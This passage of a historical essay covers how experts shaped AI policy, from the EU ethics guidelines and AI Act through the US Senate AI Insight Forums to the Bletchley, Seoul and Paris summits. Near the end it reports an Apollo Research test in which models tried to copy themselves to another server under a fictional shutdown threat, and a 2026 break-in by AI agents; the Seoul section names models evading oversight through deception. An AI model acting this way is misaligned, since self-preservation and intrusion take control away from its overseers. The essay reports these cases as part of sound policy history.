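EUobserver found that at least nine of the group's academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies, which complicates the contrast between ethicists and industry. Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory at Oxford. Floridi replied that funders had no influence on his research or advice, and no published account connects the funding with his reported threat. It is also unclear whether Google would have wanted the section removed, since its subsidiary DeepMind worked openly on general AI.

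The people who supported the section had allies outside the group. Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk sent comments on the draft (*Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*). Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk, worked with Metzinger on new text near the end, but none of it reached the final version, according to Häggström's *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

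The group's mandate partly explains the result. The Commission's list of subjects for the guidelines included present concerns such as privacy and discrimination, but not general AI. However, the Commission had also asked for advice on "mid to long-term challenges" in its call, and the group evidently thought long-term risk was within its scope when it published the draft. The state of AI in early 2019 explains why so many members found the scenarios unrealistic, but not why the group split, since all 52 members were looking at the same technology.

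### "Ethics washing" and the replies

The day after the guidelines came out, Häggström recommended *Ethics washing made in Europe*, a newspaper article in which Metzinger called them a case of ethical white-washing. In slides from March, Metzinger defined "ethics washing" as organising and encouraging debates about ethics in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. A company can do this even if its principles are good, because rules that might disrupt its business are delayed while the discussion lasts, or never come.

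The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* includes more of Metzinger's argument. He thought the central idea, "trustworthy AI," was conceptual nonsense because only people can be trustworthy. He argued that a dishonest government with reliable AI would be more effective at wrongdoing. He saw the phrase as decoration for an investment strategy. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject and praised their basis in European fundamental rights.

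Floridi replied to the critics, citing Metzinger's article among others. He argued that the guidelines presuppose existing law and could help shape new law, for example on face recognition. He added that ethics, unlike law, can recommend against something legal, such as leaving a medical decision entirely to an algorithm. More than 70 sets of AI principles already existed, so organisations could choose whichever suited them, and he said an authoritative European standard would make that harder. He disclosed that Google had funded some of his research.

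Floridi rebuts the charge that the guidelines were useless better than he rebuts Metzinger's charge of delay. The best evidence of delay comes from Pachl, who told Klöver and Fanta that the group had stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time. This shows that work on ethics held up work on law within the group. But a late start and a tight deadline would have caused the same interruption, so it does not show that anyone planned the delay, and Metzinger's definition requires a purpose.

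Pachl, the consumer advocate, and Bonefeld-Dahl, the lobbyist, then shared responsibility for drafting the policy recommendations. The group delivered 33 of them in June 2019. Pachl described the part on regulation as "rather watered-down", but it included a call to ban the mass scoring of individuals, which the guidelines had listed only as a concern.

### What the AI Act restored

Metzinger had predicted in April 2019 that only the next Commission could realistically draw red lines. It took office that December under Ursula von der Leyen and proposed the AI Act, a binding law, in April 2021. Von der Leyen (2021) wrote to members of the European Parliament the next month that the unconditional use of AI to identify people remotely in public places was "particularly intrusive". The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and its bans took effect in February 2025. The table compares the Act with the draft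 guidelines on the four subjects that Metzinger and Bergmann had proposed to rule out.

| Subject | Draft guidelines, December 2018 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | A concern, above all when public authorities score people's general moral character | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, by public and private bodies alike |
| Face recognition | A strong concern unless law or core values clearly justify it | Bans live identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people or preventing a terrorist attack |
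| Covert AI | People must always know whether they are dealing with a machine | No general ban, but providers must inform people unless it is obvious |
| Autonomous weapons | Support for a common, binding European position | Does not cover military systems |

The Act restored one of the red lines almost completely and another in part, turned the third into a duty to inform, and left out the fourth because defence remains largely a matter for national governments. It also bans practices outside the four, including software that infers employees' or pupils' emotions and the untargeted collection of face images from the internet to build databases.

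The expert group had some influence on this law. According to EUobserver, the Commission's proposal used five of the guidelines' seven requirements for trustworthy AI. But the prohibitions also had to pass through the European Parliament and the national governments, where companies could lobby but could not threaten to resign. The law can therefore still address a risk that an expert group leaves out, though the omission may have delayed the opponents of face recognition by two years.

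Long-term risk returned during negotiations on the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose AI, but in December 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, negotiators agreed that developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act's preamble lists problems of control and of alignment with human intent among these risks, close to the third example that the expert group had moved to a footnote. Artificial consciousness and moral agents did not return. The negotiators were politicians and officials rather than philosophers, so advances in AI probably explain the return of long-term risk better than the choice of experts does.

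## The US Senate AI Insight Forums, 2023

Between September and December 2023, while European negotiators were finalizing the AI Act, four US senators held nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, to ask experts what Congress should do about AI. The senators were Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and Martin Heinrich, both Democrats, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. Each meeting had its own subject and guests, so experts on different risks seldom attended the same one.

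### Nine subjects and nine guest lists

Schumer announced the forums in June 2023, in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. He argued that committee hearings, where each senator questions witnesses for five minutes, could not keep up with AI. He wanted developers, executives, scientists, workers and advocates to debate one another while legislators listened. Committees would still write the laws.

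The four senators moderated the forums. Each forum typically lasted two hours, one for risks and one for opportunities or solutions. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) reports that guests also submitted statements of up to five pages, which Schumer's office published. Accounts of the discussions come mostly from participants who spoke to journalists afterwards.

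The best record of who attended is Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023), written for the outlet Tech Policy Press. *Topics and Issues*, a web page from the trade association CDIA, lists the guests named in news reports about the opening forum.

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening forum | 22 |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
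| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as finance and health care | 16 |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 29 November | Transparency, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
| 6 December | Risk, alignment and doomsday scenarios | 17 |
| 6 December | National security | 21 |

These 165 places went to 161 people. The lists show that four guests attended more than one forum, though Miller reported only two. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alex Karp of the data company Palantir and Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association attended the first and last forums. Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, attended the forums on innovation and on risk.

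### Who sat in three of the rooms

The next table compares the opening forum with the forums on the workforce and on risk. In it, Schmidt and Bill Gates count as company guests, although both had left the companies they were known for running.

| | Opening | Workforce | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employer type** | | | |
| Companies and investment firms | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| Industry associations | 2 | 0 | 0 |
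| Trade unions | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| AI safety organisations | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Think tanks, rights groups and other non-profits | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Universities | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Field** | | | |
| Computer science and AI research | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Economics | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Life sciences and biosecurity | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Business management | 14 | 4 | 3 |
| Policy research, advocacy and union work | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| **Total** | **22** | **15** | **17** |

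The field labels are rough. The table lists executives under management because that was their job, though several at the opening forum had trained as engineers or computer scientists. The list for the risk forum is also slightly uncertain. Schumer's office's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* has statements from 15 outside guests, while Miller names two more, Ballantyne and Huey-Meei Chang, a specialist on Chinese technology at Georgetown University.

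Company chiefs dominated the opening forum, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk. The only university researcher was Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how to audit AI systems. The workforce forum had five union officials and three economists, including Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but no AI safety organisation and no company chief as famous as those at the opening forum. None of the economists attended the forum on risk.

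Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Malo Bourgon and Rocco Casagrande attended the risk forum. Bourgon ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation that had sent five people to Puerto Rico in 2015. Casagrande was from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy on biological threats. A few people from the AI safety community attended other forums, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who was at the forum on innovation.

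Most of the AI ethics researchers attended the forum on high-impact uses, held five weeks before the risk forum. They included Arvind Narayanan, Margaret Mitchell, Julia Stoyanovich and Cathy O'Neil, all known for work on the failures of deployed systems. None of these four attended the risk forum, where Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society and the data scientist Renée Cummings came closest to representing that community. The organisers thus reproduced the separation between the two literatures in their invitations, whether or not they meant to.

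### The subject came before the experts

The risks that guests discussed closely matched their backgrounds. Union officials talked about jobs, and safety researchers talked about losing control of AI. But Schumer had listed "Workforce" and "Guarding against doomsday scenarios" as subjects in June, three months before the first forum, and had promised to find experts for each. The match is therefore almost no evidence that guests brought their own concerns to the forums, though a similar match might suggest this on the other panels in this history.

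Schumer also described the risks before the guests spoke. In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks* (2023), he told the workforce forum that the first hour would cover job loss, workplace surveillance and workers' loss of power. *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023) records that he opened the risk forum by asking whether AI could help someone create a deadly new pathogen or surpass the smartest humans. The guests included a biosecurity consultant and several leading AI researchers. If Schumer had chosen AI and farming as a ninth subject, the guests would have been agronomists, and their discussion of it would not have shown that they had identified the issue themselves.

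Experts may still have influenced the choice of subjects earlier on, which a guest list would not show. Schumer said the June plan followed months of talks with more than 100 developers, executives, researchers and advocates, but the speech doesn't name them. At the risk forum he also mentioned the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter probably helped put catastrophe on the Senate's agenda, and that agenda probably led the Senate to invite Russell and Bengio, two of the letter's best-known signatories.

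The opening forum is a slightly better test because it had no assigned risk. Although no AI safety organisation was present, Schumer told reporters in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks* that the discussion had covered bias, job losses and doomsday scenarios. But he had already raised all three in some form in his June speech, and the public summary of what guests had said was his own.

### Disagreement within the risk forum

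Differences among guests who heard the same question are more informative. Schumer began the risk forum by giving each guest 30 seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", the probabilities that artificial general intelligence would end in disaster and that it would turn out well.

Bourgon gave Miller a figure in the double digits and said anything in that range was unacceptably high. Russell rejected the question, arguing that the outcome, unlike the weather, depended on what people decided. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, declined to give a number and compared the danger with other unproven ones, such as physicists accidentally creating a black hole. Andrew Ng, who had served on the AAAI panel in 2009 and now ran an investment firm, wrote of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate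 AI Insight Forum* (2023).

Russell told Miller that several people had put p(doom) at zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. If so, employer type predicted opinion much better than field did, since Ng and Russell are both computer scientists. But Russell had argued for years that advanced AI was dangerous, and nobody has published the individual answers. It is also unclear whether financial interest shaped opinion or the reverse, because people who think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it.

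Axios (2023) reported a common complaint that talk of doomsday distracted from nearer risks or helped big companies keep out competitors. According to Miller's sources, the guests quickly dismissed the idea about competitors when it came up. The idea about distraction had more support in a milder form. Okezue Bell, president of the technology group Fidutam, said many guests thought that dealing with present harms such as discrimination and disinformation would help prevent larger ones.

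### What survived into the roadmap

On 15 May 2024 the four senators, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. It offered suggestions to Senate committees and had no legal force.

Most of the money the senators requested was for innovation. They wanted Congress to reach at least 32 billion dollars a year for non-defence AI as soon as possible, and they named the agencies, research programmes and bills it should fund. A guest had mentioned this figure at the opening forum, but Connecticut Public (2024) noted that it matches a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had chaired. Schumer had also called innovation "our north star" in the June speech, so the roadmap's largest request reflects a priority that he, as convenor, held from the start.

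The senators also backed extra defence funding without naming a sum. They listed uses for it, including tests of AI models by the nuclear weapons agency and work against AI-assisted chemical and biological threats. Biological weapons had come up at the risk forum, so the senators supported part of that forum's agenda as defence spending.

Workers' concerns received weaker support. After the workforce forum, in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023), Schumer concluded that government must set rules to prevent job displacement and protect workers' rights, invest in training, and support the immigration of scientists and engineers. In the roadmap, the senators suggested legislation on training and immigration, but only "exploration" of job displacement. They did, however, endorse a specific bill to measure the effects of automation on jobs, and said that unions should have a voice as AI is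 developed and used.

Among the union leaders, Claude Cummings Jr. of the Communications Workers of America wanted a ban on abusive workplace surveillance and a right to appeal to a human against an AI system's decision. Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United wanted employers to have to prove that their systems were safe and fair, and wanted nurses to have the right to bargain over them. The roadmap's workforce section contains none of these demands, not even the one on surveillance, an issue Schumer had raised before anyone else spoke.

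This is probably because the senators included only proposals on which they saw consensus between the parties, which excluded contested demands no matter who presented them. Young had told Axios in November that he expected the most disagreement over labour. Unions had guests at eight of the nine forums, so a shortage of seats cannot explain the omission.

On discrimination, the senators insisted that existing civil rights and consumer law must apply to AI, and asked committees to fill any gaps. But they attributed worries about unintended bias to "some", and suggested that committees look at how AI affects different groups "both positively and negatively". They supported privacy more firmly, endorsing a comprehensive federal privacy law, which guests at the privacy forum had largely favoured.

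In their policy roadmap, the senators were most tentative about the risk forum's central concern. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer had called alignment research key to reducing existential risk and said the government should help it happen quickly. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) quotes the resulting proposals. The senators asked for legislation to advance research on AI risks, and for a study of whether companies and government needed a centre for sharing information about them. They placed artificial general intelligence under national security and asked committees to define it, estimate its likelihood and judge the size of the danger.

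The roadmap supported funding for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models, but included it as one item in the innovation section.

### Closed doors, company chiefs and the shadow report

Critics objected to the first forum before it began. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* described the guest list as mainly industry officials with "a sliver of civil society groups". Senators who attended could not ask questions, and the press could not attend. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who was there, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". The British government's summit at Bletchley Park that November drew similar complaints about its guest list.

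In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer called the guests "a very balanced group" that included sceptics from labour, civil rights and the industry itself. The senators later said that private discussion let people who rarely met challenge one another candidly. Some evidence supports Schumer's claim of balance. Stoyanovich, who disliked the balance of the first forum, was glad that later ones included more varied voices. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities.

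The defence is stronger for the series as a whole than for the opening forum, which more than 60 senators attended and where companies and industry associations held 14 of the 22 places. The forums of 1 November drew mostly staff because senators were busy voting, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*. Only two senators besides the hosts attended any of the risk forum. Meeting in private also didn't guarantee participants enough time to press their concerns. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity specialist at the forum on high-impact uses, said there had been no time to raise the unfairness of banks' algorithms a second time.

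After the roadmap appeared, critics turned from the guest lists to its content. Civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, published a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*, which objected to who had been directing the process. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) records praise from some in industry, including Arvind Krishna of IBM, a guest at the opening forum. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the senators had requested few explicit safeguards. The Future of Life Institute feared that leaving the details to committees would delay laws until they were too late to work.

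Reactions did not depend only on the type of organisation people worked for. Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union AFT and another guest at the opening forum, supported the roadmap in a statement the union published. Schumer defended the roadmap by saying that Congress could not solve every problem at once and that it was a base of proposals both parties could support. That is a fair answer to the charge that the roadmap was incomplete, but a weaker answer to the shadow report, since the same senators had agreed on a sum of money for innovation and on no comparable commitment to protect workers.

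## The government AI summits, Bletchley Park to New Delhi, 2023–2026

The British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. Host governments chose the guests and the agenda, while many of the same countries kept attending, so the series is a good test of how much the host influences who is invited and which risks are discussed.

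### Why Britain chose frontier AI

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, limited the meeting mainly to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. It singled out the risks of misuse, such as AI that helps someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, and of loss of control over advanced systems.

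The officials' own definition of AI safety was much wider, covering physical, psychological and economic harm, whether to one person or to the whole world. They said they took up only part of it because AI was changing so quickly and unpredictably that countries urgently needed to discuss the new dangers together, and because other bodies, including the Council of Europe and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), were already working on the rest. They said they did not want to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, but thought existing international processes and national governments could address them best.

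Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave a third reason in a speech a few days before the summit. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* quotes him as saying that existential risk was not something "people need to be losing sleep over right now", but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it happened. Russell and colleagues had made the same argument in 2016, and many members of the European Commission's expert group had found it unpersuasive in 2019.

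Leaving other harms to other bodies makes sense if those bodies act. Officials pointed to the government's white paper on AI regulation for handling those harms in Britain. But Sunak said in the same speech that Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how it could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. That is a fair question about frontier models, but a weak reason to delay regulating hiring software or predictive policing, which researchers had studied for years.

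The UK government planned for only about 100 participants, to keep the discussion small and focused. For everyone else, it arranged four preparatory events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, which represents technology companies. It also arranged question-and-answer sessions on social media. Ministers told Parliament that they had gathered views from hundreds of people and organisations in Britain. But the government published the summit's programme on 16 October, before two of the four events had been held, so contributors had little chance of changing the agenda.

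### Who was at Bletchley Park

The UK government published a list of the governments and organisations that would attend, but did not name their representatives. The list contains 27 governments besides the host, seven multilateral organisations such as the United Nations, 46 academic and civil society bodies, and 39 companies and related organisations. These add up to 119, so the limit of 100 was not strict.

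The table sorts the 46 academic and civil society bodies by their main work.

| Type of body | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 7 | Centre for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy |
| AI ethics and digital rights | 7 | Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League |
| Universities and their centres | 17 | University of Oxford, National University of Singapore |
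| Policy institutes | 3 | Brookings Institution, Carnegie Endowment, RAND Corporation |
| Others | 12 | Royal Society, Alan Turing Institute, Partnership on AI |
| **Total** | **46** | |

Several of these labels are debatable. Adding the Partnership on AI and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation, would raise the ethics group to nine. The safety group would also reach nine with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Conjecture, a start-up that works on keeping AI under control. The government listed both under industry. With or without these additions, the two communities had the same number of organisations at the summit, which is surprising for a meeting that critics described as obsessed with existential risk.

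The list of organisations doesn't show attendees' fields, since someone from Columbia University could be a computer scientist or a historian. A joint statement that some attendees issued during the summit fills in a few of the gaps. It was signed by Camille François of Columbia, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Chinasa Okolo of Brookings, Marietje Schaake of Stanford and Deborah Raji of Berkeley, who had also been at the Senate's opening forum. All five wanted governments to concentrate on harms that AI was already causing. More people from the AI ethics community therefore attended than the table suggests. The same is probably true of the AI safety community, but a full count would require the attendees' names.

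The British list included no trade union or consumer organisation. The European Commission's expert group had included both, and unions took part in most of the Senate forums that same autumn. The British list did include techUK, which represents technology companies.

### Present harms at the round tables

On the first day, guests split into eight round tables. Four dealt with risks, and four with what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do about them. The UK government published a summary of each discussion in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Three of the risk tables covered one topic each: misuse, sudden leaps in capability, and loss of control. Schaake chaired the fourth, which covered harms to society.

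Her table had to cover crime, online safety, elections and global inequality in one session. The programme of 16 October also listed bias as a subject for the session, but the description published with the summaries did not. In the summary, "societal bias" appears only as one of the problems that AI might help to solve. The group called for governments to apply existing privacy rules and to test models in real settings. It also described frontier AI's social risks as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", using the AI safety community's vocabulary for a different purpose. Job losses do not appear in any summary from that day.

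The Singaporean minister Josephine Teo chaired the roundtable on loss of control. Participants tentatively concluded that current models posed no existential risk and were fairly easy to control, since they needed human prompting and generally failed at planning over time. They were unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially escape human oversight, but found too little evidence to rule it out. They also suggested that governments might restrict or even pause some frontier development while research continued.

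Present harms are easier to find in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union (EU) agreed to. The governments noted that AI was already used in housing, employment, health and justice, and posed significant risks there. They listed fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection among the subjects that needed attention, and called them all "critically important". They then welcomed the work of existing forums on these subjects before turning to other topics.

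The next and longest passage on risk is about frontier AI. The governments named deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but did not use the word "existential". Although they also acknowledged bias and privacy at Bletchley, they promised new work only on frontier risks in the joint agenda near the end of the declaration.

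Attendance was more restricted on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which covers a session on testing new models, lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately), but no university or civil society body. According to the UK government's summary, ministers in a parallel session spent some of their time on the use of AI to spread disinformation before elections, a harm already under way.

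### The open letter and the attendees' statement

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. The British organisations that coordinated it were the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the Open Rights Group, and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* lists the main American, European and international union federations, Amnesty International and Privacy International among the other signatories.

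The signatories called the summit a closed event, "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. The TUC published the full letter, which listed harms that people already faced: employers using algorithms to fire people, lenders profiling applicants by identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and small businesses and artists losing out to a few large companies. The signatories argued that tackling these problems would lay the foundations for managing future risks.

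The guest list shows that the complaint about workers is correct. The complaint that big companies dominated the summit fits the session on testing much better than the first day, when academic and civil society bodies outnumbered companies. Two of the letter's signatories, the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, had places at the summit, but they also objected to its subject.

Attendees made the same point in their joint statement, which the AI Now Institute published. The 12 signatories included six of the seven organisations counted above under AI ethics and digital rights. They accepted that frontier models might have prompted the summit, but wanted governments to enforce existing law against current harms and write new law where it fell short. They argued there was already "a decade's worth of evidence" on discrimination, privacy failures and other damage. They also wanted research, independent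 of companies, on AI in the workplaces and public services where people encounter it. They said they were only a few of the people working on these issues and could not speak for everyone affected.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, also signed this statement. That suggests the two communities could agree on binding rules and independent testing, even while disagreeing about which danger a summit should address. Some ministers were sympathetic too. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* quotes the Dutch minister Alexandra van Huffelen, who applauded the idea of bringing in more people to represent themselves and wanted to hear more from the Global South.

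### The case for a summit on severe risk

People worried about severe risk had their own complaint, that governments had ignored them for years. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted that leading researchers had worked on AI safety for more than a decade before senior policymakers took an interest. It described Bletchley as a distinct shift from an earlier focus on "AI ethics" in policy circles.

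The European expert group's footnote on long-term risk and the AI100 panel's few lines on general systems in 2021 support this. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, added a technical reason. Frontier models could behave in unexpected and sometimes dangerous ways, and companies were raising money to build far larger ones. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, expected the company to train models 100 times larger than the most advanced ones within 18 months. The think tank said that policymakers focusing on frontier AI should not neglect older systems.

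Both communities could reasonably feel neglected. Governments had talked about bias and privacy for years but passed few laws against AI's part in them, and they had hardly talked about loss of control. A single summit on severe risk helped correct the imbalance in discussion, but it also meant that when heads of government finally gave AI their attention, nobody there represented the people AI was already affecting at work.

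### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the next meeting together on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly online, and billed it as a "mini summit". The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 governments, three multilateral organisations, 18 companies and related bodies, and nine academic and civil society bodies. The nine included the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI from the safety community, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and Humane Intelligence from the ethics side. Companies now outnumbered academic and civil society bodies, and there was still no trade union. The organisers had counted the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi as academic at Bletchley but now listed it with the companies.

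The hosts of the Seoul summit added innovation and inclusivity to safety as themes. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*, leaders also promised to include a wide range of people in discussions about AI, but the meeting had far fewer civil society guests than the one before.

The CSIS analysts saw some merit in the criticism that the extra themes diluted the series. The text on severe risk nevertheless became more precise. In the ministers' statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), 27 countries and the EU said models could pose severe risks by helping people obtain chemical or biological weapons. They also named models that evade human oversight through deception, or by copying and adapting themselves without permission. They planned to work out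 the thresholds at which such risks would become severe before the Paris summit. China is listed as a participant but did not sign. Ministers mentioned privacy, energy use and retraining, but not bias or discrimination.

The Seoul summit shows that a host can widen the agenda without dropping severe risk. But Britain co-hosted it, which limits what can be concluded from the comparison.

### Paris, February 2025: more than a thousand guests

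France renamed the event the AI Action Summit, co-chaired it with India, and made it about ten times as large. The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* reports that almost 100 countries and more than 1,000 representatives of business and civil society met on 10 and 11 February, after several days of scientific and cultural events. The organisers invited them for their wish to contribute to the debate and "in recognition of their commitment to the action promoted by the Summit", which, read literally, favours people who already agree with the host.

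No full official guest list appears to exist, so the guests can't be counted as they were for Bletchley. The French government published the membership of the five "contact groups" that prepared the summit from the summer of 2024. The press kit gives their total size as more than 700 people, while the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) puts it at more than 800. More than 500 organisations took part in five civil society meetings. The group on trust in AI involved more than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations and about 30 companies. The group on the future of work included representatives of workers' and employers' organisations, a clear change from Bletchley.

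Knott attended the Paris summit and lists some of the participants in *Paris AI Summit summary*. They include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who had all warned publicly about severe risk. Also on the list are Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, Nabiha Syed of the Mozilla Foundation, Yann LeCun of Meta, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa. The participants came from a wider range of fields than at any earlier meeting in this history, and the AI safety community was well represented.

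### What the Paris statement left out

The hosts set five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust in AI. The press kit said that the summit's documents would address cybersecurity and the "serious risks" of malicious use, and that participants would discuss discrimination. It did not mention AI systems escaping human control.

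In the final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission announced a platform for public interest AI, a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and work on AI's energy use. They warned against market concentration and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks, catastrophic harm or loss of control.

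The signatories at France's AI Action Summit asked for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy" and praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, but they named none of the severe risks that "safety" had referred to. Laura Caroli's *France's AI Action Summit*, published by CSIS, slightly overstates the change when it says that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents.

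People concerned with present harms did not get what they wanted either. The statement addresses two points from the 2023 open letter, market power and working conditions. It does not mention bias, discrimination, privacy, surveillance or predictive policing, although the governments at Bletchley had named the first three in some form.

The guests at the Paris summit, held in the Grand Palais, had no realistic chance of changing its statement. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that officials had circulated the text, ready for adoption, by 7 February. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that the final version was identical to a draft the newsletter had leaked. The contact groups had more opportunity to influence the statement, but it omits malicious use, which the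 French government had assigned to the group on trust in AI. Diplomats, rather than the experts in that group, seem to have decided what to leave out.

Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's statement. A British spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". The American government reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Neither country refused in order to defend the AI safety community, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI "will not be won by handwringing about safety".

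### The complaint changes sides

In 2023 unions and rights groups called Bletchley "a missed opportunity". In 2025 people concerned about severe risk made the same criticism of the Paris summit. In Axios' *“Don't miss out” replaces “doom is nigh” at Paris' AI summit* (2025), Bengio said that science showed major risks on a timescale that world leaders needed to take much more seriously, and that the summit had missed its chance to do so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "greater focus and urgency". Russell told Transformer that the draft's failure to address catastrophic risks was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign.

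They also objected to how the organisers had arranged the event. Governments at Bletchley had commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, and Bengio's team published it shortly before the Paris summit. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, complains that the organisers sidelined the report. The programme also included no follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

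Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, replied for the hosts. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) quotes her as explaining that the word "safety" tends to make people focus on risks and stops them from being "on the front foot". After two summits, the organisers also wanted to show that they were not "just meeting to meet". China Daily (2025) reports that she told the opening ceremony it was time to move from science fiction to the real world of AI applications. On the possibility that AI might escape human control, she said before the summit that there was "no evidence of that risk today".

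Others welcomed the change. *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, called the neglected risks far-fetched and regretted that Britain and the United States had not helped to marginalise them further by signing. Rebecca Finlay, who ran the Partnership on AI and had chaired a round table at Bletchley, was more cautious. She told Axios that the right people were in Paris and having important conversations about safety, whatever the official results.

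Bouverot had good grounds to say that nobody had lost control of an AI system in a way that did serious damage. But saying there was "no evidence" of the risk went too far even then. In December 2024, Apollo Research had reported an experiment in which several leading models tried to copy themselves to another server when faced with a fictional threat of shutdown. Such an artificial test is still evidence, though weak, of what models would do in ordinary use. The dismissal has looked worse since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

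The French government had also addressed AI safety outside the summit. Neuillé notes that it issued a joint declaration with China in May 2024 that covered safety and existential risk, and created its own equivalent of an AI safety institute a week before the summit. The most likely reason for the change of emphasis in Paris is that Macron wanted the event to attract money. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion for AI, and a summit about catastrophe would have been an awkward place to announce them.

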